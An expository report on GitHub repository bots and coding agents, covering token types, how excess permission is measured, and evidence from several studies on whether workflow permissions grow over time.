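# What research on repository bots shows about permission creep in AI coding agents

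## Repository bots, their credentials and the meaning of permission creep

A repository bot is a program that acts on a code repository by fixed rules. It may propose a library update, label a bug report, or merge a change once the tests pass. A coding agent is a system built on a large language model that reads a repository and acts on it through tools, choosing its own steps. Both need permission to read or alter some part of the project. Permission creep is the growth over time of permissions that a program holds but does not need. These extra permissions increase the damage that a faulty program, or a thief who copies its credential, can do.

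Bots have left about a decade of public records that researchers can count, whereas coding agents are newer. In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) followed 2,991 GitHub projects for two years before and two years after they adopted their first bot. They limit their conclusions to predictable, rule-based bots and call the implications for more capable agents conjectural. Findings about bots' permissions need the same caution when applied to coding agents.

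### Projects, maintainers and bots

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. GitHub, the largest host of repositories, had over 100 million developers and more than 420 million repositories in January 2023, according to *Improving Bot Identification in Collaborative Software Development on GitHub* (Chidambaram, 2025). Someone who wants to change a project opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person with write access can review and merge. Bug reports and requests go into a separate list of issues. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes and configure the repository. Chidambaram attributes the spread of bots to maintainers' workload, since on a large project every pull request needs review, testing and often a licence check.

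Most bots do one of a few jobs. Dependabot, which GitHub runs, and Renovate open pull requests that update outside libraries. Codecov comments on a pull request with the share of the code that the tests run, and CodeRabbit comments with a review. Triage bots label issues, greet new contributors and close inactive discussions. Mergify merges pull requests that meet criteria the maintainers set, and bors merges pull requests for the Rust programming language.

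Shi and Gong drew their sample from 657,115 repository-bot pairings between 2016 and 2025. They classed 78% of these as routine technical work, 20% as decisions about contributions, such as merging, and 2% as communication. These classes are a poor guide to permissions. A merge bot needs write access to a repository's contents. A dependency bot only proposes changes, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* includes the same access in its template for a credential that updates code and opens pull requests. The template also includes permission to edit workflow files, which control a project's automation, with a note to remove that permission if it isn't needed.

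How common bots appear depends on whether one counts projects, organisations, repositories or activity. Shihab, Wagner and colleagues (2022) report that over 60% of the 1,000 most starred projects on GitHub used bots, mostly for simple tasks. Chidambaram examined NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports data-science projects such as NumPy and pandas, from July to September 2024. Bots were active in 58 of its 59 organisations (shared GitHub accounts that own repositories) and in half of the 1,169 repositories. Humans made up 94% of the contributors but only 53% of the activity, with bots responsible for the other 47%. The bots' share falls to about 23% without the 75,659 pushes of code that automated workflows made in Bioconductor, a collection of biology software.

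Other counts are similarly lopsided. In files that developers edit unusually often, *Source Code Hotspots* (2026) found that bots were 2.8% of the committers but made 73.9% of the commits, and one bot made half of all commits. Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, found 105 bots among 36,875 accounts in the repositories of ten open-source Ethereum blockchain projects. Those bots wrote between 0.06% and 56.9% of the comments, depending on the repository.

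### How a bot gets access

A bot shows GitHub what it is allowed to do by sending a token, a long string used in place of a password. A bot can get a token in four ways, and GitHub's documentation describes different terms for each.

| Route | Who grants access | How finely they can limit it | When the token expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine account with a personal access token | A maintainer gives the account a role; whoever runs the account creates the token | Classic token: broad bundles of permission, over every repository the account can reach. Fine-grained token: chosen repositories and resources | Classic: no date required. Fine-grained: on a chosen date, or never if policy allows |
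| OAuth app | A user authorises it; an organisation's owner may have to approve | Broad bundles, over every repository the user can reach | When someone revokes it |
| GitHub App | An organisation's owner or a repository administrator installs it | Chosen repositories; read or write access to each kind of resource | After one hour, but the app can request another |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` of a workflow | GitHub issues it to each job, following the project's settings and the workflow file | One repository; read, write or no access to each kind of resource | At the end of the job, or after at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on the project's own |

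A machine account is an ordinary user account that software operates. In an organisation's repository, a maintainer gives the account one of five roles. *A Preliminary Study of Privilege Life Cycle in Software Management Platform Automation* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2023) ranks them from weakest to strongest as read, triage, write, maintain and admin. An individual's repository has only an owner and collaborators, so the maintainer cannot give the account a role weaker than collaborator. The account's token carries the same access as the account, minus any permissions the token's creator left out.

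GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they cannot yet do everything. A machine account that joins an organisation's repository as an outside collaborator can only use a classic token. Organisation rules can also be stricter for fine-grained tokens, even though these are safer. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains that owners can require approval for fine-grained tokens, whereas classic tokens need no approval and work unless owners have restricted them. By default, the policy also limits fine-grained tokens to 366 days and sets no limit on classic ones. These differences give someone in a hurry a reason to choose a classic token. GitHub deletes tokens that have gone unused for a year, but this does not affect a token that a bot uses every night.

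An OAuth app is a program that a user authorises to act as that user. Its permissions come in coarse bundles called scopes. GitHub gives the example of an app that only needs to read code but must ask for the `repo` scope, which also lets it edit the code and change the repository's settings.

GitHub Apps came with finer controls. An app starts with no permissions, and its developer picks the ones it will request. The person who installs the app sees and grants those permissions and chooses which repositories it can access. The app's access token expires after an hour, but the app can get a new one for as long as it remains installed, which GitHub notes can be after the person who installed it has left the organisation. The short expiry limits what a thief can do with a copied token but doesn't remove permissions the app no longer needs.

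The `GITHUB_TOKEN` belongs to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies which jobs to run and which events trigger them. A job is a sequence of steps, and a step may run an action, a reusable component that often comes from a third party. In *GitHub Marketplace for Practitioners and Researchers to Date*, Saroar, Ahmed and Nayebi (2022) counted 7,878 actions and 440 apps on GitHub's marketplace.

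GitHub works out a job's permissions in stages, starting from a default that the enterprise, organisation or repository has chosen. Benedetti and colleagues describe a restrictive default, which lets the job read only the repository's contents and packages, and a permissive one, which lets it read and write everything. The workflow file can then raise or lower the default, first for the whole workflow and then for each job. Finally, if the run comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository), GitHub cuts write permissions to read-only unless a setting overrides this, according to its *Authentication in a workflow*. As with GitHub Apps, each token is short-lived, but later jobs will get the same permissions from the same lines of the file.

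Coding agents can use all four routes. GitHub now offers Agentic Workflows, which bring agents into a project's automation for tasks such as sorting issues and working out why a test run failed. An agent on a developer's own computer has a fifth route, because it can run as the developer. The developer has usually already logged in to GitHub through its command-line program or a credential manager, and any program the developer starts can use that login. No one grants the agent access separately, so no one is prompted to limit it. Unless something on the machine confines it, the agent can do whatever the developer can do on GitHub, and often on other services whose keys are on the same disk, until the developer's own access ends.

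### Excess permission and permission creep

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Shihab and colleagues, surveying the field in 2022, still listed it as an open problem how to assure that bots request the bare minimum. To measure a departure from the rule, let *G* be the set of permissions granted to a program and *U* the set its task needs. Excess permission is the difference:

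*E* = *G* − *U*

*E* is the set of permissions in *G* but not in *U*. A program is over-privileged if *E* is not empty. Permission creep is the growth of *E* over time.

Applying the formula takes some judgement. Counting the members of *E* gives permission to edit labels the same weight as permission to rewrite the code, so a list of them is more useful than a count. *U* is also harder to determine than *G*. A bot that publishes one release a year needs its permission to publish, but eleven months of logs might not show it using that permission. Maintainers can estimate *E* fairly closely for their own projects. The log of each workflow job shows the permissions its token held, as GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* describes, and when a GitHub App makes a request, GitHub's reply lists the permissions the request required.

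Some excess is also beyond the maintainer's control. The OAuth app that only reads code has write access in its *E* because GitHub grants read and write access to code as one bundle. Narrower permissions help, such as the Moderate role GitHub added in November 2026, which allows editing issues without access to code.

In this invented example, a bot runs in a workflow and labels new issues in one repository. It needs only write access to issues. All the permissions in the table are write permissions.

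| Month | What happens | Granted (*G*) | Needed (*U*) | Excess (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bot starts work | issues | issues | none |
| 3 | A run fails. A maintainer adds access to code while hunting for the fault, finds it elsewhere, and leaves the new line in the file | issues, code | issues | code |
| 8 | The bot takes on pull requests as well, and the maintainer gives it access to them | issues, code, pull requests | issues, pull requests | code |
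| 14 | Another bot takes over the pull requests | issues, code, pull requests | issues | code, pull requests |

In month 18 the maintainer adds a third-party action to the same job as a new step, to detect which language an issue is in. The action only needs to read issues, but because it runs inside the job it can use the job's token, so all three write permissions are more than it needs.

The example shows creep arising in three ways. The grant grew in month 3, the need shrank while the grant stayed the same in month 14, and another program came to hold the grant in month 18. In month 8, by contrast, the grant and the need grew together, so *E* did not change. Something similar may have happened with a bot that Shihab and colleagues describe, which serves the developers of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The bot began by keeping two copies of the project in step and later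 also merged pull requests and carried fixes back to older versions. If its permissions grew only as much as those duties required, there was no creep.

Grants can grow with or without anyone deciding to expand them. When the developer of a GitHub App adds a permission to its list, GitHub asks the owner of each account that installed the app to approve the change, and the old permissions stay in force until the owner does. A classic personal access token can reach every repository its account can reach, so *G* grows whenever the account gains access to another repository, without anyone approving the change or editing the token.

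A shrinking need is probably the easiest of the three to miss, since nothing breaks when a bot stops using a permission. Spread to new holders is also easy to miss, because the credential's list of permissions stays the same when, for example, a maintainer pastes a token into a second script or lets five more people edit the workflow. The formula reflects this change only if one calculates it separately for each person or program that can use the credential.

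If the maintainer had instead picked the permissive default on the first day and never changed it, the bot would have held more excess permission than at any point in the table, but there would have been no creep as long as its task stayed the same. A researcher who looked only in month 14 would find both versions of the bot over-privileged and could not tell whose excess permission had grown. Most published measurements of excess permission in repository automation also cover only one point in time.

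### Permission and autonomy

Autonomy is how far a bot or agent may act without a person approving each action. It differs from permission, and a bot can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a merge bot may be able to write to the code but have to wait for a maintainer to type a command before every merge, while a labelling bot that can write only to issues may label and close them without approval.

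The merge bot has wide permission and almost no autonomy. It waits only because it is programmed to, and GitHub does not enforce the wait. Unless the repository separately requires a review, a bug in the program could skip the wait, and someone who stole the bot's token could ignore it. The labelling bot has complete autonomy but narrow permission. It might close a thousand valid issues overnight, but it cannot change any code.

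If the maintainers let the merge bot proceed without waiting for the command, they raise its autonomy but leave *G*, *U* and *E* unchanged. The same is true of a standing approval, a saved rule that lets a coding agent repeat a kind of action without asking again. The agent asks less often, but its credential gives it the same access as before. People sometimes call this greater autonomy permission creep too. It may well be dangerous, but it is a different change and requires different evidence.

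### What the public record can and cannot show

Most of what researchers know about repository bots comes from mining software repositories, which means analyzing the recorded history of many projects. They typically pick repositories, download their public events through GitHub's API or from an archive, decide which accounts are bots, and count what each account did.

Each of those steps loses some data. For *A Dataset of Bot and Human Activities in GitHub* (2023), Chidambaram, Decan and Mens began with 890 known bots, of which 685 used ordinary accounts, 165 were GitHub Apps and 40 no longer existed. GitHub's interface returns only an account's last 300 events, so they queried it every six hours for 105 days. They still had to drop 69 bots that produced more than 300 events between queries. The bot account for GitHub Actions often exceeds 300 events in less than a minute, so the busiest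 automation is the most likely to be missing from the data. Some activities, such as publishing a package, leave no event, and GitHub's data is sometimes wrong about whether a pull request was merged.

Bots are hard to identify because GitHub marks its Apps as bots but lists machine accounts as users. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports that GitHub's interface lists the merge bot of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as an ordinary user. Researchers therefore look for other signs. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) combined GitHub's label with a search for "bot" in the account name and a curated list of 385 known bots, then checked the results by hand. Such checks matter because automatic methods can mistake people for bots. Vaccargiu and colleagues found that 243 of the 337 accounts their method had flagged as bots were people. A classifier that Chidambaram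 trained on patterns of activity does better, sorting about nine in ten accounts correctly. This difficulty complicates research on permissions because the accounts that are hardest to recognise are the ones that may hold classic tokens.

Agents that run as the developer are even harder to find. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM, a program for running language models, whose output of merged pull requests had grown 21-fold. Based on account type, the paper attributes 31 of 18,213 merged pull requests (0.17%) to bots and concludes that the growth is overwhelmingly human-driven. The count of bot accounts may be accurate, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because a pull request that an agent writes on a developer's machine goes out under the developer's name, and this method counts it as human work.

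The largest gap in the data is which permissions bots hold. Public events show what a bot did, so they don't reveal permissions it has never used. The owner of a personal access token can see its scopes, but outside researchers can't. Nor can they see private repositories, where companies do much of their work. Workflow files are the main exception. Anyone can read them in a public repository, and the project's history keeps every earlier version, so a researcher can see which permissions a file requested in any given month. This is a large part of why so much of the research on permissions concerns workflows.

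A GitHub Actions workflow file that lists no permissions takes the project's default, so an outside researcher cannot tell from the file alone whether its jobs may read two kinds of resource or write to all kinds. To read an organisation's Actions settings through GitHub's interface with a classic token, a person needs the `admin:org` scope, which gives administrative access only to the organisation's owners.

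## How much excess permission repository automation holds

Estimates of how much GitHub automation is over-privileged range from under half to nearly all. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, put the share at 99.8% of workflows. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, put it at 46.3% of jobs. The two teams looked for different kinds of excess, and neither figure shows how much automation could do serious harm with permissions it doesn't need. Almost all the evidence concerns the `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

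### Permissions that workflow files declare

Koishybayev and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that only 900 (0.2%) had a `permissions` field, which limits the job's token. The rest used the default, which at the time gave the token read and write access unless a maintainer had changed the setting. The researchers counted write access as excess because they thought a service that builds and tests code should rarely need to change it.

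The team assumed values for both *G* and *U* in the formula *E* = *G* − *U*. It could not see projects' settings, and runs from forks normally get a read-only token. Some workflows also need write access, for example to publish a release or commit reformatted code, and the sample probably had a larger share of these than GitHub as a whole. The team found its repositories by searching an archive of public events for the account that acts on behalf of workflows, which picked up projects whose automation had visibly acted on the repository but missed those whose workflows only ran tests. For many of the missed projects, any write access would have been excess.

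GitHub introduced finer control over the token in 2021, and the team's search of the archive stops in July of that year. The 99.8% figure is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone had yet limited a workflow's token in the file, but it does not establish that 99.8% of workflows held permissions they didn't need. Of the 900 files that had the field, 62% restricted the token to reading.

*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a similar count from May 2026 for projects published on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. About 152,000 of their repositories had workflows, and 102,235 of these (67%) had at least one workflow without a `permissions` field. A repository with ten workflows counts even if nine of them have the field, so this figure can't be compared with a share of workflows.

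Nesbitt describes the count as an upper bound on what attackers could exploit, because the scanner reads only the files and some of these projects will have a read-only default. The count can still miss some excess permission, since a file can have the field and list more permissions than needed.

*Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) is harder to use because its figures conflict. It covers 131,168 workflows in 646 repositories, found by tracing the software behind 50 popular Python projects. It reports that 62% of workflows declared no permissions and that 38% declared them for the whole workflow instead of job by job. These shares add up to 100%, which would mean that no workflow followed GitHub's advice. But the paper's tool reported only 24,885 misconfigurations, and 11,772 of those concerned third-party components that were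 out of date or not fixed to one version. The remaining 13,113 concerned permissions, which is only a tenth of the number of workflows. Either the percentages are shares of the workflows that the tool flagged, or the count of workflows is wrong.

A workflow that declares no permissions doesn't necessarily have more than it needs, because its default may be restrictive. Declaring permissions for the whole workflow also does no harm if it has only one job.

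### What jobs hold and what their actions need

Measuring excess permission directly requires knowing both what a job's token allows and what the job does with it. *Third-Party GitHub Actions*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in August 2023, compares the two. The company built an internal tool called PiPER that reads an action's source code, finds its calls to GitHub, and looks up the permission each call requires. It ran PiPER on the 1,000 most popular actions in GitHub's marketplace. About half never touched the repository and so needed no token. One of these posts notifications to Slack. The company also reports that 94% of actions needed only two or three of the 13 kinds of permission then available, most often for contents, issues and pull requests.

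In this finding, each action counts once, no matter how many projects use it. It suggests that a maintainer who adds a popular action could often give it no permissions, but it doesn't show how often maintainers grant too many.

The company studied the 2,000 most starred projects that used GitHub Actions, which had about 6,000 workflows in total. It read the logs of runs that followed a code push, which reflect each project's settings as well as its workflow files. In 93% of the projects, at least one workflow had more permissions than its actions needed.

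The main doubt about the 99.8% figure is whether maintainers had limited the token in the settings instead of the file. The logs show that most hadn't. In 2023, 80% of the popular projects Palo Alto Networks examined specified no permissions in their workflow files, and 86% of those were over-privileged. Of the projects that did set limits, 36% still had over-privileged workflows because they listed permissions the actions didn't need or gave the same permissions to every job in the file.

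If each project belonged to only one group, these percentages would imply that 76% of projects were over-privileged, not 93%. The groups may overlap, since a project can declare permissions in one workflow and not in another. Counting projects also makes the problem look more common than counting workflows would. For example, if each project had three workflows, and each workflow independently had a 59% chance of being over-privileged, about 93% of projects would have at least one over-privileged workflow.

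The company's method is also probably biased towards finding excess. It inferred the permissions each workflow needed from the third-party actions in that workflow, so a permission that only a shell command used, for example to push a commit, would probably look unnecessary.

### Three steps that share one token

Even a maintainer who limits every job correctly can leave some excess permission, because all the steps in a job share its token. Moazen and colleagues illustrate this with a job from activeadmin, a framework for building administration pages in Ruby. The job checks the formatting of Markdown files (a simple text format common in documentation) when someone opens a pull request. Its three steps use three actions:

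- `actions/checkout` copies the repository's files onto the machine.
- `tj-actions/changed-files` finds out which Markdown files the pull request changes.
- `reviewdog/action-markdownlint` checks those files and reports problems on the pull request.

The job as a whole needs to read the repository's contents and write to pull requests (write permission includes read permission). The researchers' version of the file grants exactly those permissions.

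| Step | Needs | Holds | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout` | contents: read | contents: read; pull requests: write | pull requests: write |
| `tj-actions/changed-files` | pull requests: read | contents: read; pull requests: write | contents: read; write access to pull requests, where read access is enough |
| `reviewdog/action-markdownlint` | pull requests: write | contents: read; pull requests: write | contents: read |

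The formula shows no excess for the job as a whole, because *G* equals *U*, but it shows that all three steps are over-privileged when applied to each one separately. The excess permission to read the repository's contents adds no danger, because the repository is public and anyone can already read them. Write access to pull requests is more serious, and the researchers show how a malicious version of `changed-files` could use it to approve any pull request.

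The maintainer could split the steps into separate jobs with separate tokens, but would then have to pass files from one job to the next. activeadmin's actual workflow has no `permissions` field, so under a permissive default, each of the three steps could write to all 14 kinds of resource that the researchers list.

To estimate how common such sharing is, Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in GitHub's most starred repositories. They looked up what each action needs and called a job over-privileged if some step would have a permission that only another step needs. They found 5,986 such jobs (46.3%). The sample averages about 26 jobs per workflow, so a few very large files may account for many of the jobs. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and have since revised it with data from October 2026.

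The remaining jobs were not necessarily any better. The researchers had no data on any step's needs for 2,924 of them and only one step to consider for another 3,816, so neither group could count as over-privileged under this definition. Of the 6,175 jobs with several steps to compare, 97% were over-privileged. The rate is so high partly because a job qualifies even if one step needs to read the code and another needs no permissions.

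The researchers ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged and recorded the permissions each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step held a permission it didn't use. The number fell to 14 when the researchers excluded permissions to read what anyone can read in a public repository. If the same proportion held for the other flagged jobs, about one in six of all the jobs studied would have excess permissions beyond public reading. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers chose the 39 for the variety of their actions and left out jobs that needed outside secrets. In a private repository, the read permissions would count as excess too.

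Another test covered 42 over-privileged jobs from very popular repositories. On average, six steps per job had some kind of write access, and only one needed it. In five of the jobs, no step used write access. In 20 cases, the unneeded permissions included write access to the code, which the researchers rate as critical.

Projects store passwords and keys with GitHub as secrets, which a workflow can pass to a particular step. Koishybayev and colleagues found that steps shared these secrets as well as the token, because GitHub decrypted all the secrets a workflow mentioned into a file that every step could read. About 4,500 third-party actions received secrets directly, while 5,700 could read secrets that no one had passed to them. GitHub told the team that this was intentional for now and that it planned to restrict access.

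Excess permission also occurs in publishing jobs. In 2026, Nesbitt counted 3,819 jobs that published a Python package and also ran `astral-sh/setup-uv`, an action that installs a packaging tool and doesn't need the publishing credential.

### Why 99.8% and 46.3% do not conflict

The studies differ in what they count, which projects they chose, when they looked and what they mean by over-privileged.

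| Study | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 workflows, from repositories with automated activity between 2019 and July 2021 | Read and write access, assumed where the file has no `permissions` field | 99.8% of workflows |
| Benedetti and colleagues | Workflows in 646 repositories behind 50 popular Python projects, 2022 | No permissions declared | 62%, possibly of flagged workflows only |
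| Palo Alto Networks | 2,000 most starred projects using GitHub Actions, 2023 | At least one workflow whose token exceeds its actions' needs | 93% of projects |
| Nesbitt | About 152,000 repositories of Python packages, May 2026 | At least one workflow with no `permissions` field | 67% of repositories |
| Moazen and colleagues | 12,915 jobs in highly starred repositories, October 2026 | A step that can use a permission only another step needs | 46.3% of jobs |

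With no `permissions` field and a permissive default, the Markdown job would count as over-privileged in every one of these studies. If the maintainers gave each job in the file the right permissions, only Moazen and colleagues would still count it. If every maintainer on GitHub did this, a new count like Koishybayev's would fall from 99.8% to almost nothing, but the 46.3% would not change, because Moazen and colleagues did not look at what the files declare.

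Conversely, Koishybayev and colleagues would count some jobs as over-privileged that Moazen and colleagues would not. For example, a job with a single step that copies the code needs only to read the repository's contents, but under a permissive default it can also rewrite the code, publish packages and merge pull requests. Moazen and colleagues would not count this job because no other step shares its token.

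The counts of `permissions` fields and the logs are the relevant evidence on whether maintainers limit their workflows. The 46.3% figure reflects a limit in GitHub's design, which remains even when maintainers do everything the platform allows within a job. It would therefore be a mistake to average the two numbers or to read them as a fall from 99.8% to 46.3% between 2021 and 2026.

### Working out what a program needs

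Any direct measurement of excess depends on how the researchers establish *U*. They can use static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, or run the program and record the requests it makes to GitHub.

PiPER is a static tool. StepSecurity, a company that sells workflow protection, takes a related approach. It keeps a file for each action that lists the permissions the action needs and the reason for each. Its software combines the entries for all the actions in a job to determine which permissions the job needs. Moazen and colleagues used this knowledge base for their 46.3% estimate. Greg Tystahl of North Carolina State University's WSPR lab and seven colleagues presented Cosseter, a newer static system, in May 2026.

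Moazen and colleagues ran 39 jobs and compared what the actions did with the knowledge base and Cosseter. The jobs contained 178 job-action pairs.

| Result of the comparison | StepSecurity's knowledge base | Cosseter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings with data | 123 | 46 |
| Same permissions as observed | 105 | 33 |
| More than observed | 8 | 10 |
| Less than observed | 7 | 3 |
| More of one permission and less of another | 3 | 0 |

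Cosseter's three omissions show what static analysis can overlook. Two of the actions push commits by running Git as a separate program. Cosseter treated this as a command rather than a request to GitHub, so it did not detect that the actions need write access to the code. The third action makes its request through a helper function, which Cosseter did not trace. A maintainer who relied on these results would have granted too few permissions, and the jobs would have failed.

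PiPER may have the same weakness. Its estimate that half of popular actions need no token is probably too high if some of them contact GitHub in ways the tool couldn't recognise. Palo Alto Networks says that actions can reach GitHub in many ways, but gives no error rate.

Six of the ten cases where Cosseter listed excess permissions involved a single action, `actions/upload-artifact`, which uses a different token for its uploads. In the other four, the action might need the permission in another run. For instance, one action opens a pull request only if the job has changed files, and in the test it hadn't. It would be unfair to count this as an error by Cosseter, because removing the permission would break the job the next time files changed.

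Observation at run time has the opposite weakness. It misses anything a program doesn't do while being observed, so it tends to underestimate *U* and overestimate *E*. Moazen and colleagues reduced this problem by triggering every event and condition they could find in each workflow, but could not rule it out. Observation can also overestimate *U*, because if an action is already misusing a permission, the record will list that permission as though the action needed it. The researchers therefore recommend observing only trusted versions and reviewing the results.

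Run-time tools also differ in what they can detect. In 2023, GitHub released a monitor that watches a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions for it. Moazen and colleagues compared the monitor's results with their own for 30 jobs. Leaving aside permission to read public data, the results matched for 27. The monitor missed uploads to GitHub's container registry in two of the other jobs and an action that ran inside a container in the third. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner reads requests from within the operating system before the machine sends them, which is meant to avoid some of the difficulties of intercepting encrypted traffic.

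Gaps in coverage, as well as errors, can greatly change an estimate. Moazen and colleagues considered using Cosseter's data instead of StepSecurity's for their main count. With the same jobs and definition, Cosseter's data would have left only 1,867 jobs with several steps whose permission needs were known, so the result could not have exceeded 14.5%. The 46.3% figure therefore depends partly on how many actions StepSecurity has documented.

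### GitHub Apps and machine accounts

None of these studies measured how much excess permission GitHub Apps or machine accounts hold, and Moazen and colleagues exclude personal access tokens. The figures above therefore can't be applied to bots such as Renovate when they run as an app or under their own account.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a comparison of outside testing services by Koishybayev and colleagues. Travis CI and CircleCI asked for read-only access to code when a project was on Bitbucket or GitLab, but on GitHub such services could request only the broad `repo` scope. The services did the same job on all three platforms, so the extra access GitHub required was more than they needed. The comparison covers the permissions available in about 2021, and the team did not count how many projects granted them. Moazen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gu and colleagues that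 found over-privileged tokens across seven platforms for building and testing code, but it did not measure bots in general.

Workflow files give only a partial view of machine accounts. Koishybayev and colleagues found that about half of the repositories in their sample passed at least one secret to a workflow. Some of those secrets are presumably personal access tokens, but the file shows only the name a maintainer gave the secret, not what it permits. Nesbitt's scan found about 44,000 repositories that still appeared to use a stored token to publish to PyPI. This shows how common long-lived credentials are, but not whether they have more permissions than the task requires.

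GitHub Apps may hold less excess permission than workflows because someone has to approve an app's permissions when installing it. Palo Alto Networks points out that adding an action to a workflow requires no equivalent approval. But the person approving an app may not know whether it needs every permission, and its developer may have requested more than the current version uses.

A study could test this without access to anyone's private settings. Researchers could install popular apps in a test organisation, note the permissions each one asks for, and record the requests it makes while doing realistic work. As with actions, an app may need a permission only for a feature that the test didn't trigger. Machine accounts would be harder to study because their tokens' scopes are private.

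## Whether permissions grow over time

Most of the excess permissions that researchers have found on GitHub could have been there from the start. No study of repository bots appears to have measured the excess at two dates to see whether it grew. Several have tracked related changes over time, usually to the permission lines in workflow files, and their evidence that maintainers add limits is at least as clear as their evidence that permissions expand. There is better evidence that permissions remain after they are no longer needed, though much of it comes from outside GitHub.

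### The same workflows in 2022 and 2024

Huang and Lin (2025), in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the December 2022 and September 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows from 5,246 repositories. The earlier versions came from another team's collection of 2.7 million workflows. Huang and Lin kept only workflows that still existed in 2024, in repositories with at least 100 stars and a commit in the past month. They checked both versions for a `permissions` field, using an improved copy of a tool built by Benedetti and colleagues.

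| Where the file sets permissions | December 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16,036 (84.7%) | 14,192 (74.9%) |
| For the whole workflow | 1,710 (9.0%) | 2,944 (15.5%) |
| For each job | 1,192 (6.3%) | 1,802 (9.5%) |

The number of workflows with a `permissions` field rose by nearly two-thirds in 21 months. Both columns describe the same files, so newer projects with better habits can't explain the rise. Many maintainers went back to old files and added a field that GitHub promotes as a way to limit the token. This doesn't fit a simple account of creep, in which maintainers add access when something breaks and never return to remove it. The sample favours popular, active projects, where someone is more likely to follow security advice, yet three-quarters of the workflows still had no `permissions` field in 2024.

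A `permissions` field doesn't prove that the grant is narrow. Moazen and colleagues explain that once a file lists any permission, GitHub withholds all the others. The effect of adding the field therefore depends on both the project's default permissions and the ones the field lists.

| Default before the edit | Permission the maintainer adds | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write everything | `contents: read` | Loses all write access |
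| Read and write everything | `write-all` | None |
| Read contents and packages | `contents: read` | Loses read access to packages |
| Read contents and packages | `contents: write` | Gains write access to the code, loses read access to packages |

Huang and Lin's method counts all four edits as the same improvement, although the second changes nothing and the fourth lets the job rewrite the code. It also can't detect changes in a workflow that had the field in both years. If a job could only read the code in 2022, and its maintainer had added write access to code, packages and pull requests by 2024, the study would record no change, even though this could be a clear case of creep.

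*On the GitHub Actions Language* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Decan and Mens, 2026) reports the same trend in a larger sample of about 260,000 workflows from 49,000 repositories. The share that declared permissions rose steadily after GitHub introduced the permissions field in 2021, and reached 32.0% among recent versions. The sample includes new workflows, so part of the rise may come from files that had the field from the start. Like Huang and Lin's study, this one counted whether a file used the field, not how much access it gave.

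### What the histories of workflow files record

*An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of 236,775 workflow files from August 2019 to August 2025. Edits to permissions made up less than 1% of all changes, and 81.6% of those edits were additions. Maintainers added permissions 26,410 times for whole workflows, most often `contents: read`, and 25,708 times for single jobs. The additions for jobs were more varied and included write access to code and pull requests. The researchers conclude that workflows start with default permissions, which maintainers gradually refine.

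That interpretation is reasonable, but the count of additions can't confirm it. Adding `pull-requests: write` to a job that already lists its permissions widens the grant, but adding it to a job that had the permissive default removes every other permission. Even without creep, one would expect few removals in the first years of a new feature, when most files had no permission lines to remove. To tell whether each edit widened or narrowed access, a researcher would need to work out everything the token allowed before and after it, which outsiders can't do for files that relied on the default.

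Limits that maintainers add may also fail to reach every copy of a workflow. Many projects keep a separate branch (a parallel version of their files) for each release they still support, and each branch has its own workflow files. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, scanned workflows before and after 1.9 million commits to find security fixes on projects' main branches, then checked whether the same problems remained on release branches. When the fix concerned excessive permissions, the problem remained on 81.7% of the release branches that had the workflow.

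This is strong evidence that old grants persist, but it doesn't show that permissions grow. The researchers counted only commits that removed a weakness and introduced none, so they can't tell how many edits loosened permissions. They also note that any explicit list of permissions stops the scanner's warning, whatever the list grants. Some of the branches are probably dormant, since in a random sample of those that still had a weakness of any kind, only about 54% had received a commit in the past two years.

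### After a failed run

When a job has too few permissions, GitHub refuses its request and the run usually fails, so the maintainer soon finds out, whereas excess permissions don't cause a failure. This difference is probably the best reason to expect permission creep, but no published study seems to have tracked whether maintainers widen or narrow permissions after a failed run.

Two studies each have half of the necessary data. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues know which lines changed but didn't connect those changes to runs. They found that 22.7% of workflow histories contained a burst of three or more commits, each within an hour of the one before, and suspect that maintainers were debugging by trial and error. They left checking this against the logs to future work. They also excluded 30,922 histories that contained an invalid file, which could have removed some of the messiest debugging.

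In *Stuck on Red?*, Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026) examined 30.9 million workflow runs from February to September 2026 and grouped consecutive failures of the same workflow into streaks. About 58% of streaks ended on a new commit, and 9.2% of those commits changed the failing workflow's file, compared with 2.8% between successful runs. About 5% of all streaks (58% × 9.2%) therefore ended with an edit to the workflow file. The data don't show which lines changed, but edits to permissions can account for only part of that 5%.

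An edit that ends a streak may only grant access the job already needed, which isn't creep. *A Serverless Architecture for Real-Time Stock Analysis using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a workflow that ran its program successfully but couldn't save the results to the repository because its token was read-only. Granting write access in the workflow file fixed the problem.

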